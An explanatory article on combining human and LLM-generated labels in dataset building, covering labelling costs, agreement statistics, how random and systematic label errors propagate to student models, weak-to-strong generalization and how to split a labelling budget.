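# Combining human and machine labels: cost, quality and the errors that trained models inherit

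## What a label is, who supplies it and what it costs

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching an answer, called a label, to each item in a dataset. The label might be "hateful" for a user's comment or "response A is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and they test it by counting how often its outputs match labels it has not seen. Human labels come from people, and machine labels come from a model without a person deciding them. That model is now usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that takes instructions in words. Because a machine label can cost a hundredth as much as a human one, many datasets mix the two, and whoever builds such a dataset has to decide which labels are worth paying a person for.

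Machine labels are much older than LLMs. In the 1960s, engineers including Henry Scudder analysed pattern recognisers that kept learning from their own decisions without being given the right answers. Amazon began selling a more cautious version in 2018. Its Ground Truth service trained a model on a customer's first human labels, let the model label whatever it was confident about, and sent the rest to people. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone could describe a labelling task in a paragraph instead of training a model, and in 2023 researchers began to compare LLMs with paid annotators. Some found the models as good as crowd workers at labelling stance or emotion. Others, according to the survey of that work in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), found that a small change in the instructions could shift the labels, and that the models handled hate speech and sarcasm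 badly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes how researchers have turned to expert-level labelling, and to making the best use of a little expert time, as LLMs take over the simpler tasks.

### One comment through a mixed pipeline

A YouTube commenter writing in Egyptian Arabic told a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and that she has no choice in the matter. A labelling project has to settle thousands of questions like whether this comment is hateful towards women. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had 6,731 Arabic comments marked as sexist or not.

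They began with written guidelines. These define sexism (anything that demeans women, discriminates against them, reinforces stereotypes about them or justifies harm to them), illustrate eight types, and describe five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then screened all 77,603 comments that the two researchers had collected. They used the model's labels, which the annotators never saw, only to draw a sample with enough sexist comments. Three native speakers of the dialect labelled each comment in the sample. The researchers hid a few comments with an obvious answer in every session to catch annotators who had stopped paying attention. The final label was the one that at least two of the three annotators chose. All three chose "not sexist" for the hijab comment.

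In a mixed pipeline the machine's labels stay in the dataset. Suppose a builder has 100,000 comments and enough money for 5,000 human labels. An LLM receives the guidelines, labels everything, and attaches to each label a confidence score, a number for how sure it is. The score is calibrated if it matches the rate at which such labels are right: of the labels with a score of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. (Getting a score at all can be awkward. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, lists its absence among the drawbacks of LLM labelling, and builders often make do by putting the same question to the model several times and counting the answers.)

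The next step is routing, which means deciding for each comment whether a person or the model labels it. A simple rule is to give people the 5,000 comments with the lowest scores. The human and machine labels then go into one dataset with a coverage, or machine-labelled share, of 95%. Whether 95% is too much depends on the builder's error tolerance, which is the largest share of wrong labels he or she will accept. Finally, a smaller model, called the student, trains on the merged labels. The LLM is called the teacher.

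GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested, marked the hijab comment as sexist. If that label had carried a score of 0.9, it would have skipped human review and gone straight into the student model's training data. GPT-5.6 Terra made this kind of error repeatedly. Of the 89 comments that it wrongly marked as sexist and that two smaller trained models labelled correctly, 35 were religious advice or advice about modesty.

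Builders can also choose comments for people to label by active learning, which means picking the items whose labels will improve the model most. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) traces one of its basic rules, "least confidence", to a 1994 paper by David Lewis and William Gale. The builder trains a model on a few hundred human labels, runs it over the unlabelled comments and asks people to label those it scores with least confidence. A comment with a score of 0.51 goes to a person before one with 0.97, because confirming what the model already gets right would hardly change it. The builder then retrains the model and repeats the process. Routing by confidence may well pick the same comments, but its purpose is to make the dataset correct, so it sends people the items that the machine is most likely to have mislabelled.

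### Accuracy and agreement

To score a label, the scorer compares it with a reference label, which is treated as correct and is usually a human majority or an expert's judgement. Accuracy is the share of labels that match their reference labels. It misleads when one answer is rare. If 95 of 100 comments are harmless, a program that marks everything harmless is 95% accurate but finds none of the five harmful comments.

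Agreement measures allow for this by taking out what chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often the two would match if each handed out labels at the usual rate but at random. The program that marks everything harmless matches the reference on 95% of comments and would match it on 95% by chance, so its kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It copes with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and it can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

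alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give an example in which an LLM and human experts each scored how specific ten student study goals were, from 0 to 2. They agreed on three goals, and the LLM scored the other seven one point higher. The observed disagreement, measured as the average squared difference, is 7 × 1² ÷ 10 = 0.7. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over all 190 possible pairs of the twenty scores (two 0s, nine 1s and nine 2s), which is (18 × 1 + 18 × 4 + 81 × 1) ÷ 190 = 0.9. Alpha is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, which is poor. Because all seven differences were in the same direction, Fang and colleagues read the LLM's written reasons and found that it was scoring goals higher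 for being measurable and actionable, which is different from being specific. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.89.

On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a common convention is to require at least 0.7. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of online arguments that reached 0.723, with seven crowd workers labelling every sentence. Agreement is often below 0.7 on tasks that require judgement. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators reached 0.53 on a version of kappa for three people. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), academics had the seemingly routine task of recording how research papers describe their annotators, and alpha between them was only 0.585. The best of six LLMs reached 0.606 against the academics' final labels.

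### Why a human label is not simply the truth

Carelessness explains less of this disagreement than one might expect. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine annotators correctly labelled an average of 98.3% of the obvious comments hidden among the others, but they disagreed on 34.1% of all comments. The three Moroccan annotators each marked between 33% and 55% of comments as sexist. Annotators who were reliable on clear cases were using different thresholds for sexism. Slips and changes of mind add a little more disagreement. When the annotators were shown 96 earlier comments again, they repeated their own answer 93.4% of the time.

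Merging labels by majority vote hides disagreement between annotators. A comment that two of three annotators call sexist gets the same label as one that all three do, so for a third of this dataset the final label doesn't show that someone disagreed. The minority is sometimes right. Hartmann had 73 people and more than 40 LLM set-ups label whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. The majority vote of 48 people with some background in English or linguistics was 86.2% accurate, while the best single annotator was 95.7% accurate on a smaller set of comments.

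People also misread instructions, sometimes in the same way. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), two of the students who labelled restaurant reviews marked every topic that a reviewer had not mentioned as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. In Hartmann's study, the instructions were partly at fault. They classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants followed the logic of the definitions and answered "generic". Hartmann scored those answers as wrong, then revised the categories after reading the participants' comments. The LLMs had mostly applied the inconsistent rule as written, which helped their scores.

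Labels collected from people may have been produced with an LLM. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help but could not rule out that some students and crowd workers had used one. Users of a finished dataset also cannot always judge how its labels were produced. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an LLM to audit 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing, and found that papers often leave out the annotators' training, their pay and how well they agreed with each other.

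### What the dataset is for

How best to divide a budget between people and models depends on how the labels will be used. Training a model tolerates label errors better than any other use. The model learns from the pattern across thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out, and extra labels may help more than better ones. Donhauser and colleagues trained the same models on four versions of a dataset, labelled by crowd workers, students, an LLM and an expert. On the easier task, naming the topics in a sentence and the feeling about each, one fine-tuned model's F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false findings) stayed between 84.9 and 86.4 for all four sources. The source mattered on the harder task, which also required marking the exact words. There the F1 score was 71.5 with the expert's labels, 66.2 with the LLM's and 65.5 with the crowd's.

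A model that labels most items correctly can still give a poor estimate of a quantity. Suppose a platform wants to know what share of 10,000 comments is hateful, and the true figure is 500, or 5%. Its model catches 90% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it labels almost 95% of all comments correctly. But it flags 450 + 475 = 925 comments, so the platform reports 9.25%, nearly double the true share. Running the model on a million more comments would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Fang and colleagues warn that such errors also distort regression coefficients and p-values.

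The platform should spend part of its money on an audit sample, a random subset of items that people label to measure or correct the machine's errors. Comments picked out by active learning or a pre-screening model are unsuitable because the sample has to be random. For example, the majority label is "sexist" for 42.3% of Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset, but they had searched for sexist comments, so this figure should not be taken as the rate on YouTube.

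Testing a model takes fewer labels than training one, but they need to be better. If a tenth of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a worse model that shares the mistakes can beat it. Contested items make the score even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two smaller trained models disagreed with the majority label on 30–45% of the comments that had split Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones, and it is hard to say how many of those disagreements were errors. For test labels, the money is best spent on having several people label each item and giving them time to argue about it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this for 72 labelling tasks, with 26 categories to fill in for each, and estimated that the staff time cost about €6,300.

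### What labels cost in 2026

Crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through platforms such as Prolific, mostly cost well under a dollar per label. Donhauser and colleagues paid £0.41 for each example that three people labelled, or about 18 US cents a label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, reports a cost of $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per LLM label. Hartmann paid crowd workers 41 cents a label but had to discard 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price of a usable label to 93 cents, compared with 69 cents for local students. Per correct label, however, the crowd was cheaper, at 60 cents compared with 85 for the students.

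Expert rates depend heavily on the country and the profession. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal models on Chinese civil cases, reviewers with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour through a Chinese annotation service. Annotators with biomedical training in the United States earned $50 an hour in *MedFabric* (2026), and licensed physicians earned $4 per item in *ProMedical* (2026). Recruiters for AI companies advertise much higher rates, up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a physicist, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. The people who take the better-paid work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

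The price of a label depends on the annotator's hourly rate and how long each label takes. Undergraduates paid $5 an hour to check short tutoring exchanges for *SafeTutors* (2026) took about two and a half minutes on each, which comes to 21 cents. At the same pace, an annotator paid $50 an hour would cost about $2 per label, and an attorney paid $400 an hour almost $17.

Machine prices vary even more. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) gives estimates from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label depending on the model, a factor of 14,000. At the upper price, finding the dictionary form of every word in a collection of 100 million words would cost $28 million. The cost ratio, the price of one machine label divided by the price of one human label, therefore also varies widely. For their restaurant reviews, Donhauser and colleagues estimated at most $0.0025 per example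 with a model on their own hardware and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. With crowd labels at $0.18 each, the cost ratio is at most 0.014 for the first model and about 2 for the second.

These figures leave out the time spent writing and testing prompts, and Fang and colleagues think labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project. Hartmann declined to price the LLM labels, reasoning that AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss.

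## Random and systematic label errors, and which of them a trained model inherits

The case for buying mostly machine labels, even at today's uncertain prices, is that they cost far less than human labels, most of them are correct, and the errors average out when there are enough labels. By this reasoning, a builder who spends nearly the whole budget on machine labels gets a better dataset for the same money.

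The claim about cost holds for most models, but not for the most expensive ones. Whether most of the labels are right depends on the task, and a few hundred human labels are usually enough to check. The doubtful claim is that errors average out, which is true of random errors but not of systematic ones.

Random error is unrelated to an item's content. It occurs, for example, when an annotator's attention slips or when an LLM that samples its answers picks a different label on a second run. Systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of item. Fang and colleagues give the examples of an LLM that scores everything higher than human annotators do, keeps misclassifying certain topics, or does worse on the language of some demographic groups.

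### What a randomly wrong label is worth

Suppose a builder wants to know whether comments containing a certain phrase are hateful more often than other comments. The true rates are 60% for comments with the phrase and 40% for the rest. An LLM labels them all, with a 15% error rate for hateful and non-hateful comments alike, whether or not they contain the phrase. Among comments with the phrase, it correctly labels 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% as hateful and mislabels another 0.4 × 0.15 = 6% as hateful, for a total of 57%. The same calculation gives 43% for the rest, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 20.

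If labels flip at rate e, a true share p becomes

observed share = e + (1 − 2e) × p,

so every gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. The chance scatter in a share barely changes as long as the two answers are about equally common. Scatter falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring a gap that is only 1 − 2e times as wide, with the same relative precision, takes 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Each machine label is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. At e = 0.15 this is 0.7² = 0.49, and two machine labels replace one human label.

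| Random error rate | Worth of one machine label | Machine labels needed to replace one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 0.49 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

If a machine label costs a hundredth as much as a human one, it is the better buy up to an error rate of 45%, where it is hardly more informative than a coin toss. A student model that only has to choose the likelier answer can also reach the right one without any correction for label errors. If 57% of the comments containing a phrase are labelled hateful, that is still more than half, so a student with enough examples learns to mark such comments as hateful, just as it would have from clean labels.

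Replacing a clean label takes more machine labels when one answer is rare. If only 5% of comments are hateful, random flips at the same 15% rate raise the observed share to 18.5%, because far more harmless comments than hateful ones are flipped. A builder who knows the error rate can correct the share, but the correction increases the random variation in the estimate, so it takes six or seven machine labels to replace one clean label.

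The harm from a label error depends on how the labels are used as well as on the type of error. When a researcher uses labels to predict another variable, random errors bias the estimated relationship, and adding more labels of the same quality does not correct it. Fang and colleagues simulated a study in which students' goal-setting scores predict their performance, with a true slope of 0.50. Random errors in the scores cut the estimated slope to 0.29, while adding one point to every score, which is a systematic error, gave an estimate of 0.49.

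### Why volume does not cure a systematic error

For an estimate based on n labels,

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n.

Buying more labels reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias. Suppose that half the comments in a collection are sexist but an LLM's labels put the share at 55%. The bias is 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error however many comments the LLM labels. A clean label on an evenly split yes-or-no question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so an estimate from n clean labels has an expected squared error of 0.25 ÷ n, which equals 0.0025 when n is 100. No number of these machine labels will therefore give a better estimate, on average, than 100 clean human ones.

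At the prices in the study of German TikTok, $0.083 for a human label and $0.001 for an LLM label, $1,000 buys a million machine labels or about 12,000 human ones. The machine labels miss the true share by 5 points, while the human labels typically miss it by about half a point. If the machine's bias were only one point, matching its accuracy would take 2,500 clean labels. But the platform described earlier, whose model reported 9.25% of comments as hateful when the true figure was 5%, would have got an equally accurate estimate by having people label 26 random comments.

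(These sums treat the human labels as clean. If the annotators all misread the guidelines in the same way, their labels have a bias of their own, and paying for more of them won't remove it either.)

An LLM's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors favour one label. Suppose two LLMs each label 90% of a collection correctly, and half the items in it are sexist. If the first makes equally many errors in each direction, its estimate of the share of sexist items is exactly right, but if the second errs only towards "sexist", its estimate is 10 points too high. Asking the same LLM five times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Using a different LLM helps only if it doesn't share that bias.

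The same thing happens in training. Suppose an LLM mistakes religious advice for sexism, as GPT-5.6 Terra tends to, and marks 70% of such comments as sexist where annotators would mark 10%. A student model trained on its labels will learn to mark religious advice as sexist, and training on more of those labels will reinforce the error.

### Errors that come from the task and errors that come from the model

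Before paying to reduce an LLM's errors, a builder needs to know whether a better model or prompt could remove them. Some errors arise because the task is ambiguous, and human annotators make them too. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these task-inherent errors from errors specific to the model. They give the LLM's instructions to two people who did not help make the reference labels, and count how often their labels differ from the reference.

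If people are wrong on a share h of items and the model on a share m, Xu and colleagues attribute

m × h ÷ (h + m)

to the task and the rest to the model. With people wrong on 10% of items and the model on 20%, the task accounts for 6.7 points of the model's error and the model for 13.3.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to four tasks from education research, such as rating how grammatical a sentence is or how far a teacher builds on what a pupil has just said. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model-specific part, while the task-inherent part changed by less than one percentage point on each task. Better prompts showed the same pattern. They conclude that the task-inherent part limits what prompting can achieve, and that a builder can estimate it cheaply with a small model.

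That conclusion depends heavily on the formula. If people are wrong on 10% of items and a model improves from 30% wrong to 20%, the task-inherent part falls only from 7.5 points to 6.7, so the formula would produce some of the stability whatever caused the errors. The formula also uses only the two error rates, not whether the people and the model were wrong about the same items. The human error rates in the main results come from two graduate students who labelled 20 items per task.

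Sorting errors by size may be the more useful part of the method. On a scale with ordered levels, a one-level error usually reflects a blurred boundary between levels, while a larger error suggests that the annotator has misunderstood the concept. In the task about building on a pupil's remark, people were mostly off by one level, and 200 more labelled examples improved the LLM substantially. When classifying tutors' moves, people mostly made larger errors, and prompting barely helped the LLM.

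Xu and colleagues call task-inherent errors "systematic" and model-specific errors "random", but these terms are easy to misread. A model-specific habit, such as flagging religious advice, recurs on one kind of item, so for training purposes it is systematic.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A student model doesn't inherit all of its teacher's errors. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues demonstrated weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student trained only on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than that model. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes one of their cases, in which GPT-4 learned from the labels of a GPT-2-level model and did nearly 20% better than its teacher on language tasks. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used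 the weak model to stand in for the people. For dataset builders, the effect raises the hope that a good student will correct for the errors in cheap labels by itself.

It is odd that a student model can outperform the teacher that labelled its training data, because training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show three ways this can happen. The first involves ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalising large weights, and so pulls predictions towards zero. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty smooths that noise away. Second, the form of the student's penalty can suit the task better than the teacher's. Third, a student with broad earlier training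 can learn the easy, task-specific part of a problem from the teacher's labels and use what it has already learned for the hard part.

Moniri and Hassani also prove when the ridge mechanism fails. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, a student trained by ordinary ridge regression can never beat the teacher. An over-penalised teacher gives answers too close to zero, and the student's own penalty can only move them closer. If the student has more features than training examples, it may be unable to beat even a noisy teacher, or may do so only with a penalty inside a certain range.

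Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a compatible view by analysing training step by step in linear regression. They split the student's error into a mismatch between what the two models can represent, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. A strong student filters out much of the teacher's noise and so approaches what the teacher would have learned without that noise, but this filtering doesn't reduce the mismatch.

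### Which of the teacher's errors the student copies

In Xue and colleagues' more exact account, a pretrained model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and fine-tuning can be treated as learning how to weight those numbers to produce a label. Some directions in the representation, which they call the principal part, vary strongly and in the same way from one sample of data to the next. The rest is closer to noise. A model can use the rest to memorise its training examples, but this has almost no effect on how it labels new ones.

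It follows that the student copies a teacher's error only to the extent that its own principal directions can express the error. Write y for the list of true labels on the student's n training items, P_T for the operation that keeps the part of the labels the teacher's principal directions can express, and P_S for the same operation with the student's. Then, for large samples,

gap = ‖P_S (y − P_T y)‖² ÷ n,

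where the gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those it would have made after training on true labels. The term y − P_T y is what the teacher could not learn, and applying P_S picks out the part of this that the student absorbs.

Xue and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy case. The true answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the teacher's only input is a feature that mixes y with unrelated noise. If 60% of the feature's variance comes from y, the teacher's best label is 0.6y plus some noise. The shortfall of 0.4y contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the label's mean squared error, and the noise contributes 0.24, for a total of 0.40.

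The student has one clean feature equal to y and many features of pure noise. It fits the teacher's labels almost perfectly, including their noise. On new examples the memorised noise disappears, and the student predicts 0.6y. Its mean squared error is 0.16, compared with the teacher's 0.40. More labels do not reduce this error, because the shortfall of 0.4y is proportional to the clean feature, which the student represents best.

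The theorem assumes a fixed representation with a simple linear layer on top, so Xue and colleagues tested it on real models. They measured how far the directions that the teacher lacks overlap with those that the student has, which requires no labels, and compared this overlap with the student's error. The two were strongly correlated across 150 small models predicting the properties of molecules and 52 LLMs on language tasks. The correlation held even when they retrained an entire 7-billion-parameter student on labels from 28 smaller LLMs.

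If an LLM mislabels sexist comments for no discernible reason, a student model trained on its labels has no pattern of mistakes to learn. But if the LLM consistently labels religious advice as sexist, the student can easily learn that rule, because any model that has read much Arabic probably represents religious advice distinctly. A more capable student is better at ignoring random errors, but it may also represent more of the topics on which the LLM is consistently wrong, and so learn more of those errors.

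### Two equally accurate teachers

If the student filters some errors and copies others, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its students will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise. For a student that learns the best fit within a fixed set of features,

student's error = A + inherited error,

where A is the error that would remain after training on perfect labels, and the inherited error is the part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express.

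Imagine a student that reads a comment but not the thread around it. Some comments are hateful only in context, so even perfect labels leave it with an error, say A = 2. Its teacher reads both and has an average squared error of 5, of which one component is 4 and the other is 1. If the larger component concerns the thread, the student cannot learn it and inherits only the 1. Its error is 2 + 1 = 3, and it beats its teacher. If the larger component concerns the wording, the student inherits the 4. Its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse than its teacher. The teachers' scores are identical in the two cases. (The figures are Li and Cai's. Their example is purely geometric, with no comments in it.)

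Li and Cai show that weighting label sources in proportion to their accuracy can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the error in excess of A. Accuracy weighting gives almost no weight to a source with large errors that the student would have filtered out, even though the student should have relied on that source.

Unlabelled data cannot show which mix of label sources is best. Li and Cai construct two situations in which a builder would see exactly the same labels from the same two sources, and would get the same results from any number of trial student models. In one, the best mix gives the first source a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and in the other the weights are reversed. The builder can tell the two situations apart only by using labels known to be correct. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many sources there are to compare, not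 on the size of the student. In simulations where the comparisons were unrelated to each other, it rose from 175 to 749 as the number of comparisons went from 2 to 256.

How often the problem arises in practice is unknown. The theorems cover squared error and linear students, and all of the experiments use artificial data. In one simulated set of teachers, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they were structured. Nobody has yet measured this correlation for LLM annotators and the models trained on their labels.

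### Spurious correlations and minority groups

There is better evidence for one kind of structured error, the spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but is unrelated to what the label means. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model can label most pictures correctly from the ground alone. It then fails on the minority that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach.

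Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study what happens when a student learns from a teacher's labels under these conditions. The result depends on how the share of minority items in the teacher's training data compares with their share in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. When the shares are equal and there are enough machine labels, the student always improves on its teacher. As the shares move apart, the improvement shrinks by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the difference, and it can become a loss that no number of labels will repair. In one example, the teacher's training data has 40% minority items and the student's has 10%, and the student does worse than its teacher whenever the minority and majority groups are sufficiently distinct.

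Liu and colleagues derived this for regression, then tested it on image classification with five pretrained vision models and four datasets. In one dataset, Waterbirds, models must tell water birds from land birds, and only 5% of the original training pictures (the minority) show a bird against the wrong background. Adding minority pictures to balance a dataset is the standard remedy for a spurious correlation. Doing this to the student's data helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but made the student worse when the teacher had learned from the skewed original data. A likely reason is that a teacher trained on few minority pictures labels them badly, so a balanced dataset contains more of its worst labels.

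A builder can create such a mismatch without noticing, for example by developing a labeller on a random sample of comments and then running it on a collection in which a keyword search has raised the proportion of difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which items belong to the minority. After the first round of training, they retrain the student on the items it is most confident about, with a loss function that penalises it less for disagreeing with a label. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and imbalance, with mean relative gains between 4.3% on one dataset and 11.7% on another. In Waterbirds, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21%. All three failures occurred where the teacher's data was skewed and the student's was balanced. In that situation, any gain in accuracy comes partly from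 removing minority items from the training set, since the student tends to be less confident about them.

### Learning which machine labels to trust

The student's confidence is only an indirect sign that a label is right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a separate small network to score the teacher's labels. The network takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on a different dataset without known answers. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

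Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery, the student's improvement as a percentage of what it would have gained from the same number of true labels. In their general knowledge tests, they trained the trust function on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it to score labels on five others. One teacher, the 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2, was right only 43.1% of the time. A student 13 times its size had an accuracy of 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 80.9% after training on the trusted ones. Training on true labels gave 81.2%, so the trust function raised recovery from 12% to 96%.

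In five of eight such pairings of teacher and student, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels. They were better in one and worse in two. In mathematics, recovery was between 89% and 92%, but selecting labels without regard to trust already recovered between 73% and 85%, so the trust function added only 6 to 20 points.

Chess gave the most mixed results. Students from the Qwen3 family mostly matched or beat training on true labels, and the largest solved 44.1% of puzzles, compared with 39.9% when trained on true labels. The two larger OLMo2 students recovered only 76% and 78%. To explain the Qwen3 advantage, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The largest student still solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A little came from teacher moves that are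 marked wrong in the dataset but that a chess engine rates at least as highly as the official solution.

The method needs questions with known answers in the same format, because a trust function trained on one format, such as multiple-choice questions, works less well on another, such as chess puzzles. It also needs the teacher's internal activations, which companies don't normally expose when they sell access to a model. And it can only learn to recognise mistakes that the known answers reveal. If the reference labels reflect the same mistaken view of religious advice as the teacher's labels, the trust function will give those errors high scores.

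Stricter standards leave less data. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set an error tolerance of 10% and used a small set of correct labels to choose the cut-off, the trust function kept 16.1% of the machine labels. In chess, it was also more likely to keep labels for easier puzzles. They have not tested whether it discards more of the items about particular groups or viewpoints, but Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it does. A builder who wants the dataset to cover those items will need another source of labels for them.

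## Dividing a training budget between a few accurate labels and many cheap ones

People can supply the missing labels, but their price limits how many a builder can buy. Suppose the builder has a fixed sum, B, to spend on labels for one student model. If a human label costs c_h and a machine label costs c_m, the builder can buy any numbers n_h and n_m that satisfy

c_h × n_h + c_m × n_m = B.

If a human label costs $1 and a machine label costs $0.10, a $100 budget can buy 100 human labels, 1,000 machine labels, or a mix such as 50 human and 500 machine labels. The best split is the one that produces the most accurate student model.

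If the machine's errors were all random, buying a mix of human and machine labels would never be the best choice. Each machine label would be worth a fixed fraction of a human label, roughly (1 − 2e)² at error rate e, so the builder should spend the whole budget on whichever kind gives more value per dollar. At a tenth of the price, machine labels would be the better choice at every budget as long as fewer than 34% of them were wrong.

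When machine labels have a systematic error, the better choice of label depends on the size of the budget. The LLM in the earlier example overestimates the share of sexist comments by 5 percentage points. At these prices, spending B dollars on its labels gives an expected squared error of 0.0025 + 0.25 ÷ (10 × B), while spending B dollars on human labels gives 0.25 ÷ B. The machine labels are therefore better only for budgets below $90. Training a model is more complicated than estimating a share, because a student model can learn from one kind of label and then from the other.

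### Three budget regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, were the first to map this trade-off systematically for language models. They turned standard language tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed ending fits a short passage. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model that they had trained on 8,000 correct answers. The student was Llama-3 8B, which is 16 times as large, and the accurate labels were the datasets' own answers. They assumed prices of $1 for an accurate label and $0.10 for a cheap one. The budget did not include the 8,000 answers used to train the small model, so the results apply to a builder who already has a cheap labeller.

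The student trained on cheap labels until its score on held-out items stopped improving, then did the same with accurate labels for other items. Buying only cheap labels worked best at budgets up to $64. That amount buys 64 accurate labels, which are too few for the student to learn the task, or 640 cheap ones, at which point it is still improving. A mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, where the student had learned most of what it could from cheap labels but the budget could not buy enough accurate labels to train it on those alone. Buying only accurate labels worked best at $1,024 and above.

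The table shows results for this method at five budgets, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%. Mallen and Belrose report the percentage of labels in the best mix that are cheap, and the last column converts it into a share of the money.

| Budget | Student's accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
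| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

At $257, the best mix was about 1,220 cheap labels for $122 and 135 accurate ones for $135. A dataset can therefore be 90% machine-labelled even when the budget is split almost evenly. At $1,025, the best mix still included about 420 cheap labels, but they cost only $42. Since the accuracy figures are uncertain by about two points, this mix is close enough to buying only accurate labels.

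The boundaries between the regimes depend on the price of a cheap label. When Mallen and Belrose raised it to $0.50, the same method reached only 63% at $257, and at $1,025 it was best to buy no cheap labels. Cheap labels can be this expensive in practice. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that labelling a video with a commercial model cost 0.34 to 0.51 times as much as a human label, though a model on the company's own hardware reduced this to 0.068. Better cheap labels also shrink the range of budgets in which mixing is worthwhile, because the student performs better when trained on them alone.

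Some changes improved the student's accuracy without increasing the budget. At $65, putting two labelled examples in its prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. At $257, buying accurate labels for the items that the student was least sure of after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. That gain is within the margin of error, and training had to stop halfway to wait for the labels.

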